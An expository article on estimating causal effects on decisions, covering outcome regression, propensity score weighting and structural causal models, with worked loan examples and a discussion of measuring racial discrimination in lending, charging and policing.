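# Outcome regression, propensity score weighting and structural causal models for estimating causal effects on decisions

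## Causal effects, confounding and a worked example

Causal inference is the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen if something were different, such as if a patient took another drug or a loan applicant had a clean credit record. Comparing existing groups is not enough to establish this. A lender may approve applicants with clean records more often than applicants without them, but the two groups probably differ in other ways that could explain some or all of the gap. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, so that the groups are alike on average. Researchers can't randomly assign people's credit records, sex or race, so they usually have to estimate how such attributes affect decisions from data on past decisions.

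Three standard techniques estimate the causal effect of an attribute on a decision. Outcome regression models the decision, propensity score weighting models who has the attribute, and a structural causal model specifies how every variable in the problem arises. All three rely on the same few definitions and assumptions.

### Potential outcomes

Suppose a lender is deciding whether to approve a woman's loan application. Let T = 1 if her credit record is clean and T = 0 if it is not, and let Y = 1 if the lender approves the loan and Y = 0 if it refuses. The potential outcome Y(1) is the decision she would get with a clean record, and Y(0) is the decision she would get without one. The effect of the record on her is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if she would be approved only with a clean record, 0 if the decision would be the same either way, and −1 in the unusual case where she would be approved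 only without a clean record. Statisticians call the attribute or action under study the treatment, and write it A in the general case.

An effect always compares two conditions. In the words of Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", so the effect of a clean record means its effect relative to a record that is not clean. (Holland also required that each person could have been in either condition, which in his view lets schooling count as a cause and rules out race and gender, a restriction still in dispute.)

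The lender decides on each application only once. If the applicant's record is clean, we observe Y(1) and can never observe Y(0). Suppose she got the loan. The lender may have approved her only because her record was clean, or may have been willing to approve her anyway, and her file looks the same in both cases. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) describe it as, in a sense, a missing data problem, because one of the two values is missing for every person.

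Holland saw two ways out. A scientist with a piece of laboratory equipment can try one condition, then the other, and assume that the equipment has not changed in between. That works for light switches and rather badly for people. The statistical way out gives up on the individual and asks about the average over a population, the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

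where E stands for the population mean. The second form is the useful one, because some people can supply information about the mean of Y(1) and other people about the mean of Y(0).

The effect on the treated, ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], averages the same difference over only those who have the treatment (the bar means "given that"). Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, recommend it for questions such as whether a program works for its participants. An estimand is an exact quantity of this kind, which the analyst fixes before choosing a method.

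### A thousand loan applicants

A fictional lender has decided on 1,000 applications. Its files contain the credit record T, the decision Y and one covariate, X, which is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise.

| Applicants | Number | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, clean record | 480 | 384 | 0.80 |
| Steady job, record not clean | 120 | 84 | 0.70 |
| No steady job, clean record | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
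| No steady job, record not clean | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |

The lender approved 504 of the 680 applicants with clean records, a rate of 0.741, and 124 of the 320 without, a rate of 0.388. The raw gap, which does not account for jobs, is 0.354.

Now look within each job group. Among applicants with steady jobs the gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and among those without it is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If these are the true effects in the two groups (the assumptions that would make them so come below), the ATE weights each by its share of all applicants:

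ATE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22

Put as head counts, the lender would approve 720 of the 1,000 if everyone had a clean record and 500 if nobody did. The ATT uses the job mix of the 680 people with clean records instead:

ATT = (480/680) × 0.10 + (200/680) × 0.40 = 0.188

It comes out lower because people with clean records mostly have steady jobs, and for them the record matters least.

So the raw gap overstates the average effect by more than half, because 80% of applicants with steady jobs have clean records, against 50% of the rest, and the lender favors applicants with steady jobs whatever their record. The clean-record group would therefore have a higher approval rate even without clean records. If all 680 of its members lacked one and the approval rates in the table still held, the lender would approve 376 of them, or 0.553. The approval rate among applicants who actually lack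 a clean record is 0.388. This difference of 0.165 comes from differences between the applicants in the two groups, and adding it to the ATT of 0.188 gives the raw gap of 0.354, up to rounding.

A steady job is a confounder here because it is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, which makes their association differ from the effect. A mediator is a variable that the treatment affects and that affects the outcome. If the lender computes a credit score from the record and decides partly on the score, the score is a mediator, and part of the record's effect passes through it. An analyst who wants to estimate the whole effect should therefore not adjust for the score.

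A causal graph shows such claims as arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph for the loan data has arrows from job to record, from job to decision, and from record to decision. The arrows may not form a loop, which means that no variable is its own ancestor (*Causal Diagrams*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry). Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, points out that the substantive assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since each one represents an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

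The table does not determine the causal graph, because the same numbers could arise if employers checked credit records before hiring and the arrow ran from record to job. A steady job would then be a mediator, and with no other common causes, the total effect of a clean record would be the full 0.354.

### Identification and estimation

A causal effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the assumptions, would determine it. Estimation is the separate problem of approximating the effect from a finite sample. More data of the same kind can reduce estimation error, but it can't make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. In the lecture slides *Causality Module*, Evans (2024) therefore puts identification before estimation. The analyst chooses a causal quantity, checks that it is identifiable, and only then chooses an estimator, which is a rule for calculating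 an estimate from a sample.

Pearl explains that an effect is not identifiable if two causal models generate the same observed data but imply different values for the effect. If the lender in the loan example lost the column for jobs, only T and Y would remain. Those data could come from the model behind the table, where the ATE is 0.22. They could also come from a model in which jobs affect neither T nor Y and a clean record raises the approval rate from 0.388 to 0.741, so the ATE is 0.354. Both models produce the same proportion of each combination of T and Y, so more rows would not distinguish them.

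For estimation the vocabulary is that of ordinary statistics. Imagine drawing many samples of the same size and computing the estimate in each. The bias is the distance between the average of those estimates and the true value. The variance is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The root mean squared error combines the two into the typical size of a miss:

RMSE = √(bias² + variance)

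An estimator is consistent if it closes in on the true value as the sample grows.

If the proportions in the table hold in the whole population, the raw gap is a biased estimator of the ATE, with a bias of 0.354 − 0.22 = 0.134. With 1,000 applicants per sample, its standard deviation is about 0.032, so its RMSE is about 0.137. With 100,000 applicants, the standard deviation falls to 0.003 and the RMSE to 0.134. Larger samples can't reduce the RMSE below the bias, which is what Pearl means when he says that confounding bias interferes "regardless of sample size".

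### Three assumptions

The step from the table to an ATE of 0.22 used three assumptions, and none of the three techniques can do without them.

Consistency links the potential outcomes to the data: if a person has treatment value a, then the observed Y is Y(a). Wang and colleagues warn that this is unrelated to the consistency of an estimator. Consistency requires "a clean record" to mean one definite thing. If one credit bureau defines it as no missed payment in two years and another as no default ever, and the lender treats the two differently, then Y(1) has no single value. Evans gives the parallel case of an analyst who lumps together two training courses from different providers as one treatment.

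The notation also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that this can fail when units compete for resources, and loan applicants may compete for a lender's capital. The lender in the example made 628 loans. If it has no capital for more, giving everyone a clean record would leave the total at 628 instead of raising it to the 720 calculated from the ATE.

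Ignorability is the assumption that, given the covariates, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, written Y(t) ⊥ T | X for t = 0 and t = 1, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among the 600 applicants with steady jobs, the 480 with clean records and the 120 without would have to fare equally well if all of them had clean records, and equally well if none did. This could fail because of savings. People with savings miss fewer payments, so if the lender also looks at bank balances, the 480 would do better than the 120 even with identical records, and the gap of 0.10 would overstate the effect. A direct test would need the decisions the 480 would have got without clean records, which are not in the files. Evans says that the assumption is not testable, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of how the lender works and how people come by their credit records.

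Overlap means that every covariate profile has a non-zero chance of each treatment value. The example satisfies this, since the chance of a clean record is 0.8 with a steady job and 0.5 without. If all 600 applicants with steady jobs had clean records, the table's second row would have no approval rate, and the data would not show how the lender treats applicants with a steady job and a blemished record. Wijayatunga (2014) likewise notes in *Causal Effect Estimation Methods* that the treatment's effect may be impossible to calculate in any subgroup where everyone has the treatment. Unlike ignorability, overlap can be assessed from the data, by counting the people in each cell.

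With the assumptions in place, the argument takes one line:

E[Y(1) | X] = E[Y(1) | T = 1, X] = E[Y | T = 1, X]

Ignorability gives the first equality, because within a job group the people with clean records are representative of the whole group. Consistency gives the second, and overlap guarantees that there is somebody to average over. The same steps work for Y(0). Subtract, average over the population's values of X, and the result is

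ATE = E{ E[Y | T = 1, X] − E[Y | T = 0, X] }

The right-hand side contains only observable quantities, so the effect is identified. This is the calculation that gave 0.22. Wang and colleagues trace it to 1844, and early epidemiologists called it direct standardization.

### Three techniques

With one yes-or-no covariate, the analyst can read everything needed from a four-row table. Twenty such covariates make about a million profiles, nearly all of them empty in any real dataset. The analyst then needs a model to fill the gaps, and the techniques differ in what they model.

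Outcome regression fits a model that predicts the decision Y from T and X, uses it to predict each applicant's outcome with and without a clean record, and averages the difference. In the loan data, the table itself can serve as the model. Applicants with a steady job get predictions of 0.80 with a clean record and 0.70 without one, and everyone else gets 0.60 and 0.20. The averages over all 1,000 applicants are 0.72 and 0.50. With many covariates, the predictions depend on the form chosen for the regression, and if almost all applicants of some type have clean records, the prediction for that type without one is partly guesswork.

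Propensity score weighting models who has the treatment instead of modeling the decision. The propensity score e(X) is the probability of a clean record given the covariates, and each person is weighted by one over the probability of the treatment value they actually have. Only one in five applicants with steady jobs lacks a clean record, so each of those 120 counts five times and together they represent all 600. After weighting, the people with and without clean records have the same mix of jobs, and a plain comparison of their approval rates gives 0.22. The score is useful because it replaces a long list of covariates with one number. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that adjusting for the score is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates, though their own applications were matching, grouping and regression on the score rather than weighting.

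A structural causal model describes how every variable comes about. For the lender it consists of three equations:

X = f_X(ε_X)
T = f_T(X, ε_T)
Y = f_Y(X, T, ε_Y)

Each ε stands for the other influences on that variable that are not in the files. To find the effect of a clean record, the analyst replaces the equation for T with T = 1, leaves the other two equations unchanged and calculates the approval rate, then does the same with T = 0. For the graph above, the effect is again 0.22. The analyst has to assume more than with the other techniques, because the model specifies how the whole system works. But the analyst can also use the same model to answer other questions, such as how much of an effect runs through a mediator.

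### Two traditions

Outcome regression and propensity score weighting, in the form they take here, come from the potential outcomes tradition. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published its founding paper in 1923, and it appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He imagined an urn for each variety of a crop, holding one ball for each plot of a field. Each ball was marked with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn makes the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, so only one variety's yield can be observed on each plot. This limit was named the Fundamental Problem sixty years later.

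Neyman wrote about field experiments, and the American statistician Donald Rubin extended the idea to nonrandomized data. Rubin (1972), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, concluded that researchers should randomize whenever they can, but that carefully controlled nonrandomized data are a reasonable and often necessary substitute. The journal version, Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, became the standard reference, and Holland called the approach "Rubin's model". The propensity score followed in 1983.

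The structural causal model belongs to a graphical tradition whose best-known figure is the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His 1995 paper drew on the geneticist Sewall Wright's path diagrams from 1921 and on the equation systems of 1940s econometricians. Pearl credited Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 proposed representing an intervention by removing an equation.

For most practical purposes, the potential outcomes and structural causal model frameworks can be translated into each other, though their proponents have long argued about which is better. The potential outcome Y(t) is the value the last structural equation gives when T is set to t, f_Y(X, t, ε_Y). Pearl showed that ignorability corresponds to a condition one can check on the graph. Wijayatunga found that both frameworks lead to the same formula for the ATE when treatment and outcome are binary, and derived the weighting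 estimator from the graphical framework. He adds that two analysts may still get different estimates from the same data if they estimate the probabilities in the formula differently.

The translation is not perfect. Wang and colleagues observe that the graphical notation for interventions cannot express the ATT, which concerns people who already have the treatment, because the notation describes what happens when everyone's treatment is set to a value. Structural models can express the ATT, but in their usual form they assume that the ε terms are independent of one another, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. For three yes-or-no variables like those in the loan data, Wang and colleagues count 123 free parameters in a model that assumes only ignorability and 19 in a structural model with independent errors. Estimating the ATE requires none of the 104 extra restrictions, and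 many of them would remain untestable even in a randomized experiment.

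## Stating which effect is meant

In the loan data, a clean credit record raises the approval rate by 0.22 on average. If the treatment is race instead, E[Y(1) − Y(0)] could stand for several quantities with different values, even though the notation looks just as definite. Estimation cannot settle which one is meant, so the analyst first has to decide which attribute changes, when it changes, for whom, and through which paths the change may affect the decision.

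For a credit record, these choices are fairly easy. Suppose the credit bureau deletes a missed payment the day before the lender opens the file. The attribute is an entry in a file, the change comes just before the decision, and the people are the 1,000 applicants. Their jobs and savings stay the same because those came earlier. People call the result of this change the effect of a better credit record, but they also use that phrase for the effect of having paid every bill on time for ten years. That history might have changed an applicant's savings and even her job, so its effect need not be 0.22.

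The effect of being seen as Black is harder to specify because it depends on who does the seeing. A loan officer may infer an applicant's race from a name and decide within minutes. Teachers, landlords and employers made the same inference over the previous thirty years, and their decisions may have shaped the applicant's job and credit record. An analyst who wants the loan officer's contribution should hold job and credit record fixed. A regression that does this is wrong for estimating the effect of a lifetime of being seen as Black, because job and credit record are mediators of that effect.

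The choice of which causal paths to include can reverse a conclusion. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, note that Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants in 1973, while the rates within departments were roughly equal. If sex influences which department people apply to, the overall gap includes that path and the comparison within departments excludes it. Some methods estimate path-specific effects, which keep only the effects that travel along paths deemed fair (essay in Phenomenal World, 2019), but the data can't determine which paths are fair.

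### Whether race can be a treatment

Many statisticians in the potential outcomes tradition would reject the question about race altogether. Their slogan, from Holland, is "no causation without manipulation". The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between that same person's outcomes under two conditions.
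2. The difference has a meaning only if the person could have been in either condition.
3. Race is an attribute of the person, and a person whose race changed would "no longer be the same unit", in Holland's words.
4. So nobody has a second potential outcome, and a claim that race caused a refusal can report only an association between race and refusals.

Timing is a separate difficulty, because if race is fixed at birth, schooling, income, speech and credit record all come after the treatment, and adjusting for them removes part of its effect. Kohler-Hausmann borrows a term from the philosopher David Lewis, who called a counterfactual "backtracking" if it requires a different past. Her example is the effect on Washington's Metro ridership of Hillary Clinton, rather than Donald Trump, taking office in January 2017. Clinton could have taken office only after a different election, so the supposed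 treatment comes with many other changes. Similarly, imagining a 23-year-old Black man as suddenly white requires imagining a different 23 years of life.

The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused defining an effect with finding it in data. An effect can be defined in theory even if no data would ever reveal it. Pearl and others likewise define the effect of race by setting the race variable in a model to another value, whether or not anyone could do so in life. Pearl found a legal counterpart in the employment case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2019), where the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. Makhlouf and colleagues also treat gender as an ordinary treatment, but they concede that observing the outcome a female candidate would have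 had as a man would require going back in time and changing her sex.

These replies weaken the second premise, since a definition does not need a feasible experiment. They do less to resolve the problem of timing, because "set race to white" does not specify whether the applicant keeps her current job and credit record, and the effect depends on whether she does.

### Changing what the decision maker perceives

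In 2011, the legal scholar James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed avoiding both difficulties by defining the treatment as the race that the decision maker perceives, rather than the applicant's own race. An experimenter can change the race a loan officer perceives by putting a different name on the same application, as résumé experiments do. The treatment also happens at a definite time, when the officer reads the name. Everything settled before then, including the applicant's job and credit record, counts as a covariate that the analyst may adjust for.

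The proposal still requires consistency and no interference, now applied to decision makers. As Kohler-Hausmann points out, "Black" must then be the same treatment for every decision maker however the perception arises, so a name, a photograph and a voice on the telephone would all have to produce the same decision. Greiner and Rubin acknowledged another drawback, that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". If the credit record in the file reflects an earlier employer's discrimination, the loan officer who relies on it is not held responsible for that discrimination.

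The choice of when the treatment occurs also determines which covariates an analyst should not control for. In 2015 a federal court considered whether a North Carolina sheriff's office discriminated against Latino drivers. The government's expert had analyzed 20,059 traffic stop forms, and the judge faulted him for leaving out details such as how drivers behaved toward the deputies. But deputies observe that behavior after they have seen the driver, and their own conduct may have provoked it. Kohler-Hausmann notes that controlling for such details is a mistake in Greiner and Rubin's framework, because they may be effects of perceived ethnicity.

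A related approach replaces the whole person. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) use the encounter, defined as an officer's sighting of a civilian, as their unit. They imagine a civilian of another race in the same place, at the same hour, doing the same thing. The treatment then includes skin tone, dialect and clothing together. This is a bigger change than replacing the name on a form, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal.

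### Whether perceived race can be separated from the rest

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the move to perception also fails, for a conceptual rather than a practical reason. On the constructivist view she defends, race is a system of social meanings that grew out of slavery, segregation and much else, and skin color and names are only signs of it. An experiment that changes race "and nothing else" has to treat it as a bare physical mark, like freckles. She compares this to measuring the effect on a country of being Germany rather than Uruguay. Removing history, institutions and language to isolate the Germanness would leave nothing to act as the treatment.

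Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that a decision maker interprets the rest of a file in light of the person's race, so making two files match on one dimension makes them differ on another. Suppose a prosecutor has files for a Black arrestee and a white arrestee, neither of whom has a prior arrest. If the prosecutor believes that Black people have a higher lifetime risk of arrest, the Black arrestee's clean record will be surprising but the white arrestee's will not. If both were arrested at the same location in a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white arrestee will seem out of place.

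Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that choosing what to hold fixed is a moral judgment about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, though analysts tend to present it as a technical matter of removing confounders. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests. On their account, this shows discrimination against white people only if prosecutors ought to give prior arrests the same weight for both groups. Someone who thinks the police arrest Black people too readily may deny that they ought to.

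Naftali Weinberger defended structural causal models against this criticism in 2022, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). Another, more practical answer is to define the effect by an experiment. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues define the effect of race on charging by imagining that someone changes the word "white" to "Black" in an arrest report. The effect is the resulting change in the charging rate, whatever the word brings to a prosecutor's mind. It includes any change that occurs because she reads the arrest history differently.

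I​t seems to me a sound answer as far as the number goes.

Stating which effect is meant does not settle whether the estimate shows discrimination, which is Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main concern. They argue that empirical tests of discrimination rest on assumptions about what race is and what fairness requires, and that researchers should state these assumptions. They do not claim that such tests are impossible.

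### When an earlier decision selects the sample

Decisions about people usually come in sequence, and the data often leave out the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white callers, alike in every other respect, ask a lender about a loan. A clerk invites 500 of the Black callers and 800 of the white callers to apply, choosing at random within each group. An underwriter then approves 60% of each group's applications. Perceived race has no effect on the underwriter's decisions. Over the whole process, however, 30% of the Black callers and 48% of the white callers get loans, so the effect is −0.18. Both results are correct, but a file that contains only applications can be used to estimate only the effect on the underwriter's decisions.

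In that example the clerk's choices left the two groups of applicants comparable. Knox and colleagues study what happens when the first decision does not, using police records, which contain the people officers stopped and omit those they saw and let pass. An invented example shows the problem. Officers have 100 encounters with minority civilians and 100 with white civilians, in identical circumstances:

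| Encounters in each group | Minority civilians stopped | White civilians stopped | Chance of force if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault: 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Jaywalking: 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Nothing conspicuous: 50 | 0 | 0 | none stopped |

Officers use force in 9 of the 50 minority stops and 5 of the 10 white stops, so the recorded rates are 0.18 and 0.50. The white rate is higher because all the white stops are for assault, while most of the minority stops are for jaywalking. A plain comparison of the rates ignores this difference, and its result of −0.32 suggests bias against white civilians.

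The true effect depends on the estimand. Over all encounters, officers use force against 9 in 100 minority civilians and 5 in 100 white civilians, so the ATE is 0.04. Among the 60 recorded stops, the average effect is 0.067, because the 40 jaywalkers would not have been stopped if they had been white, and 4 uses of force would have been avoided. Knox and colleagues also define a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of race on force with the stop held fixed, as if the officer were compelled to stop a white jaywalker too. Here it is 0, since force depends only on the offense once a stop has happened.

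If the records listed the offense, the analyst could compare assaults with assaults and correctly find an effect of 0 for them, but there would be no white jaywalking stops to compare with the minority ones. Knox and colleagues argue that the records omit much of what distinguishes encounters, such as an officer's suspicion. To estimate the ATE under their other assumptions, including that circumstances are comparable and that officers report all force, researchers in principle need only the total numbers of minority and white encounters within levels of the covariates. In the example, dividing the 9 and 5 uses of force by those totals gives rates of 0.09 and 0.05.

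Police departments rarely have such totals, so Knox and colleagues calculated corrected estimates for New York City under an assumed share of discriminatory stops. An analysis that ignores selection implies that racial bias led officers to handcuff about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians between 2003 and 2013, while their corrected estimate is about 56,000. The corrected estimate depends a good deal on the assumed share, and Knox, Lowe and Mummolo revisited the values used for it in one of the article's tables in a later *Corrigendum*.

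### The effect at the second decision

Gaebler and colleagues accept that the first decision may be discriminatory and ask what an analyst can still learn about the second. Their case has two decision makers. A police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the file and decides whether to bring charges. Let M = 1 if the officer made an arrest, S = 1 if the prosecutor perceives the arrestee as Black and 0 if as white, and Y = 1 if the prosecutor brings charges. Their estimand is the second-stage sample average treatment effect:

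SATE_M = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 1]

The change in the prosecutor's perception of race comes after the arrest and before the charging decision. The analyst may condition on the arrest and the officer's report because both come before this change, even though they come after the officer's own perception of race. If the change in race came before the arrest instead, conditioning on the arrest would generally bias the estimate.

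Two assumptions identify the effect. One is overlap among arrestees. The other is subset ignorability, which is ignorability within the arrested group:

Y(s) ⊥ S | X, M = 1, for s = 0 and s = 1

The assumption would fail if, say, prosecutors relied on witness statements that the analyst lacked, and the police collected such statements more often in white arrestees' cases. Under the two assumptions,

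SATE_M = Σₓ { E[Y | S = 1, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | S = 0, X = x, M = 1] } × P(X = x | M = 1)

This is the standardization formula from the loan example, applied within the arrested group.

A biased arrest does not bias the estimated effect on the prosecutor's decision. Suppose officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence. The analyst adjusts for any weakness that shows in the file, and a prosecutor who knows only the file can't act on weakness that doesn't show. The analyst needs data on everything that influenced the prosecutor, which is a shorter list than everything that influenced the officer.

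Gaebler and colleagues checked the argument by simulation. They set discrimination in arrests and in charging at five levels each and generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of the 25 combinations. The simulated prosecutor considered race, criminal history and the officer's report, which could itself be biased. When the analyst had all three, the estimates centered on the true effect however discriminatory the arrests were, and the 95% confidence intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time. Without the officer's report, the estimates were too low in every setting, and the intervals contained the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time. Simulated Black arrestees were less likely to have been dealing drugs, and an analyst without the reports could not see that their cases were weaker.

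They then used data on felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019 to fit a linear regression of the charging decision on race or gender and the recorded features of each case.

| Comparison | Arrestees | Raw charging rates | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men against women | 34,871 | 51% and 45% | 0.025 | 0.014 to 0.037 |
| Black against white | 25,918 | 51% and 50% | −0.008 | −0.018 to 0.002 |

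Charging rates for similar men and women thus differ by 2.5 percentage points, less than half the raw gap. For race, the interval includes at most 0.2 points of extra charging of Black arrestees. But it accounts only for sampling error, and the data lack some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that an omitted factor as influential as criminal history could not reverse the sign of either estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offense could reverse the sign for race. They conclude that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging in this county. For race, that conclusion is reasonable only if the missing evidence matters much less than the alleged offense.

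By design, the estimates also exclude any discrimination in the arrests. Among 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly identical rates. Of the 748 people they charged, 62% were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. If officers arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in white people, charging both groups at the same rate preserves that disparity, so the effect can be zero at the charging decision but large over the whole process. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further and reject separating the prosecutor's discrimination from what came before, since earlier arrests helped to form what prosecutors perceive when they perceive race.

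The analysis also has no natural starting point. Gaebler and colleagues point out that an analyst could begin at the arrest, at the stop, or when the department chose which neighborhood to patrol. Even birth is not a clean starting point, because the parents' race came before it.

### How far the two sides disagree

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo answered an early draft in September 2020 with *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They call subset ignorability a knife-edge condition, one that holds only if several quantities happen to balance exactly, which they see no reason to expect. In the example of assaults and jaywalking, officers would have to use force equally often in both kinds of stop. Where encounters with minority and white civilians also differ from the outset, the bias from those differences would have to cancel the bias from selection exactly.

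Their proof concerns one officer who makes both decisions and whose unrecorded suspicion or mood affects both. They list conditions under which subset ignorability holds other than by chance, and one is that no unrecorded factor influences both the selection and the later decision. They find this implausible for a single officer. It is much more plausible for a prosecutor who never met the arrestee, when the analyst has the prosecutor's whole file. Gaebler and colleagues treated the number of decision makers as unimportant in their draft, but in the revised paper they call cases with a single decision maker challenging, especially police use of force, because it is hard to imagine altering perceived race once the officer has begun to act. The two sides are therefore closer on these cases than their language suggests.

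The usual analysis may understate or overstate discrimination. Knox and colleagues conclude that it understates it, but *bias both ways*, an undated note, traces this conclusion to their assumption that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. In the note's counterexample, diligent officers stop many people and seldom use force, while lazy officers stop few people but are violent, especially toward minorities. Together, they use force on 300 of 800 stopped minority civilians and 60 of 600 other stopped civilians, a gap of 0.28. The controlled direct effect is 0.25 and the ATE is 0.12, so the usual analysis overstates both. This remains true if the numbers change slightly.

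Data on the missing encounters would help more than further argument about the sign. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes new estimands for this setting and argues for using mobility data, which record where people go and so give some evidence of whom the police could have encountered.

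## Choosing what to adjust for

The loan files in the worked example contain one covariate, so the analyst had little to choose from. Real files have dozens of columns, and with all three techniques the analyst has to choose which ones to adjust for. Adjusting for all of them can make the estimate worse, because adjusting for some variables removes bias but adjusting for others creates it or makes the estimate less precise.

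### The back-door criterion

In a causal graph, two variables can be associated through any path between them, whichever way its arrows point. A causal path follows the arrows from treatment to outcome and carries part of the effect. A back-door path starts with an arrow into the treatment, and any association it carries is bias. The analyst wants to block every back-door path and leave the causal paths open.

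A path through a mediator (A → M → Y) or a common cause (A ← X → Y) is open until the analyst conditions on the middle variable, which means comparing people who share its value. A path through a collider, which is a common effect of two variables (C in A → C ← W), is closed until the analyst conditions on the collider or one of its effects.

Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, from 1993, turns these rules into a test. A set of covariates Z satisfies it for the effect of A on Y if

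1. Z contains no variable that A affects, directly or indirectly, and
2. Z blocks every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A.

In symbols,

Z ∩ De(A) = ∅ and (A ⊥ Y | Z) in G*

where De(A) is the set of variables that A affects, G* is the causal graph without the arrows that leave A, and ⊥ here means that Z blocks every path. If both conditions hold, ignorability holds given Z, and with overlap

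P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The expression do(A = a) means setting everyone's treatment to a. The right-hand side is the standardization formula from the loan example, with Z in place of X.

Three small loan graphs show what conditioning does. In the first two, the record also affects the decision directly.

| Role of the variable | Path | Gap without adjustment | Gap with adjustment | True effect |
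|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job as confounder | record ← job → decision | 0.354 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Job as mediator | record → job → decision | 0.354 | 0.22 | 0.354 |
| Premium account as collider | record → account ← savings → decision | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

The data on the original thousand applicants fit both of the first two graphs, but adjusting for jobs is right only under the first. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019) note in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment* that observational data generally cannot reveal the causal graph, but can narrow it down to a class of graphs under further assumptions.

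A new example with 400 applicants illustrates collider bias. There are 100 applicants for each combination of clean or blemished record and large or small savings. The lender ignores the record and approves 80% of those with large savings and 40% of the rest, so the approval rate is 0.60 both with and without a clean record. The bank offers a premium account to anyone who has a clean record or large savings, and the analyst compares only account holders. Those with clean records still have an approval rate of 0.60. Those without clean records must have large savings to qualify for the account, so their rate is 0.80, and a clean record appears to lower the approval rate by 20 percentage points.

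Colliders can also come before the treatment. Suppose punctual people tend to have clean records and good landlord references. Family wealth also helps people get good references, and the lender favors applicants from wealthy families. The path record ← punctuality → reference ← wealth → decision is closed at the reference. Adjusting for the reference opens it, and also adjusting for punctuality or wealth closes it again. So the common rule of adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment is unsafe.

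Selecting a sample sometimes conditions on a variable before the analysis begins. In the example of assaults and jaywalking, race and offense both affected whether police stopped someone, and the police records contained only stops.

If no set of recorded covariates blocks every back-door path, adjusting for covariates cannot identify the effect. Another strategy might, such as front-door adjustment, which uses a measured mediator.

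### Predictors of the treatment and predictors of the outcome

Some variables lie on no back-door path, so adjusting for them is optional as far as bias goes, but it still affects precision. In a linear model with n people and a valid adjustment set Z, Henckel and colleagues' result gives the variance of the estimated effect in large samples as

Var(τ̂) ≈ (1/n) × Var(Y | A, Z) / Var(A | Z)

Here τ̂ is the estimate, and each variance on the right-hand side is the residual variance from a linear regression on the variables after the bar. Adjusting for a covariate that predicts the outcome shrinks the numerator, which makes the estimate more precise. If the covariate predicts the treatment, adjusting for it also shrinks the denominator, which reduces precision because the analyst learns about the effect only from the variation in treatment that the covariates don't explain.

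Suppose the credit record is a score with variance 1, and loan amounts have variance 1 among applicants with equal scores. With 1,000 applicants, no confounding and no adjustment, the standard error of the score's estimated effect on the loan amount is √(1/1000) = 0.032. Suppose also that one of two credit bureaus is stricter, and that which bureau holds the file explains 75% of the variation in scores but has no other connection to the loan. Adjusting for the bureau leaves only a quarter of the variation in scores, which doubles the standard error to 0.063. If the purpose of the loan is unrelated to the score and explains half of the variation in amounts among applicants with equal scores, adjusting for purpose instead of bureau lowers the standard error to 0.022.

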